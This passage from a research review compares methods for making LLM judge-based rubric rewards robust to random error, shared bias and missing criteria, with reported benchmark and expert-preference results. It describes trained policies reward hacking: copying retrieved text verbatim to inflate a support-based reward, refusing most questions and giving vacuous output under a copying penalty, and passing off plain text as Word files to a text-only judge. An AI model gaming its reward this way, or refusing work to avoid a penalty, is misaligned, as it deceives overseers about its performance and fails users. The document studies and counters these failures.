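Yin and colleagues trained each policy three times. The ordinary reward used for comparison also averaged five verdicts, so the difference comes from the filter and not from repeated grading. Over five test sets, the filter raised the average score from 30.6 to 33.7 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and from 43.9 to 47.5 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

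The filter raised the smaller policy's HealthBench score from 46.2 to 49.7, whereas removing the same share of criteria at random lowered it to 43.1. The random removal hid the same criteria throughout training, while dropout chooses new ones at each step, so this result doesn't contradict *Rubric Dropout*. The two studies disagree more about POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ. It beat the ordinary reward in every test by Yin and colleagues, but a modified version did worse than ordinary training in the *Rubric Dropout* experiments. Yin and colleagues averaged five verdicts from a stronger judge, which may have given POW3R less noisy differences between rollouts.

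GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in both training and testing, but this method also has the best human evidence of the four. In blind comparisons on 100 HealthBench questions, experts preferred the filtered policy's response on 72 and the ordinary policy's on 9. On 100 law and finance questions, they preferred the filtered policy's response on 79 and the ordinary policy's on 18.

The reported agreement of more than 95% between the filtered signal and experts is harder to interpret. On the law and finance questions, wrong verdicts by GPT-OSS-120B fell from 27.8% of all decisions to 1.8%. The filter dropped only 15.1% of decisions, so even if all of them had been wrong, wrong verdicts should still have made up 12.7%. Something else must have differed between the two measurements, possibly the experts' labelling, since they could choose "drop" only when assessing the filtered signal.

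The method requires many judge calls. These can run in parallel, and the filter added less than 3% to training time compared with an ordinary reward that used the same number of verdicts. But the judge occupied 16 GPUs, while the smaller policy trained on eight.

### Matching the method to the fault

Random error, shared bias and missing criteria need different remedies. Shared bias here means a mistake that multiple judges make consistently, such as giving credit to any answer with a confident tone.

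| Method | Random error | Shared bias | Missing criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | No | Slows its exploitation | No |
| ProRubric | No | Not tested | Partly, through failure clauses |
| RaRE | Partly | No | No |
| *RAR²* | Yes | No | No |

*RAR²* treats a consistent mistake as reliable, and Yin and colleagues found that stability and accuracy can conflict. When they made the judge always choose its most probable next token, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than with extended reasoning. RaRE can catch a bias that only one of its two judges has. If both have it, they agree, and the rollout stays in training. Rubric Dropout hides a criterion that the policy exploits, but a confident tone would still earn credit on the remaining criteria.

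Missing criteria are a different problem, because no way of processing the existing verdicts can reward a quality that the rubric never mentions. Failure clauses add some of the missing criteria, so ProRubric partly repairs the rubric before training. A rule outside the rubric can also help. In the Berkeley experiments, a simple length penalty halved the length of the GPT-4o-mini policy's responses and slightly raised its score.

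### When a penalty creates a new exploit

A penalty can also make matters worse. In Nagori's retrieval experiments (November 2026), a common format penalty raised verbatim copying from 27% to 99%. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) explains why copying is attractive to a policy that answers questions from retrieved passages. Its reward favours sentences that the passages support. Let $\rho$ be the share of sentences that the policy copies, and let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the rates at which the passages support copied sentences and sentences in the policy's own words. The expected reward is

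$$s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

Copied sentences are almost always supported, so $s_c$ is larger than $s_a$ and each copied sentence raises the reward. If $s_c$ were 99% and $s_a$ were 80%, increasing the copied share from 30% to 100% would raise the reward from 0.86 to 0.99, even if the answers became less useful.

With ordinary GRPO, the reward reached 98.9 out of 100. The copied share rose to 72.8%, answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share containing the exact correct answer fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. A penalty for copying reduced copying to 11.8%, but the policy then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, 67.4% of its output was vacuous, and the share with the correct answer fell further, to 20.2%. A KL penalty held copying at its original level but also led to emptier answers and more refusals.

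A strict format rule can work well when it checks something the task requires. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), a policy had to produce files such as spreadsheets and Word documents. A judge that saw only the text gave partial credit for plain text saved under a Word file name, and the policy increasingly produced such files. The researchers added a program that runs before rubric grading and sets the reward to zero if a file is missing or invalid. The training reward collapsed after step 40 without this check but kept rising with it. The rubric still graded the contents of every valid file, so the policy couldn't earn a high reward from the format alone.
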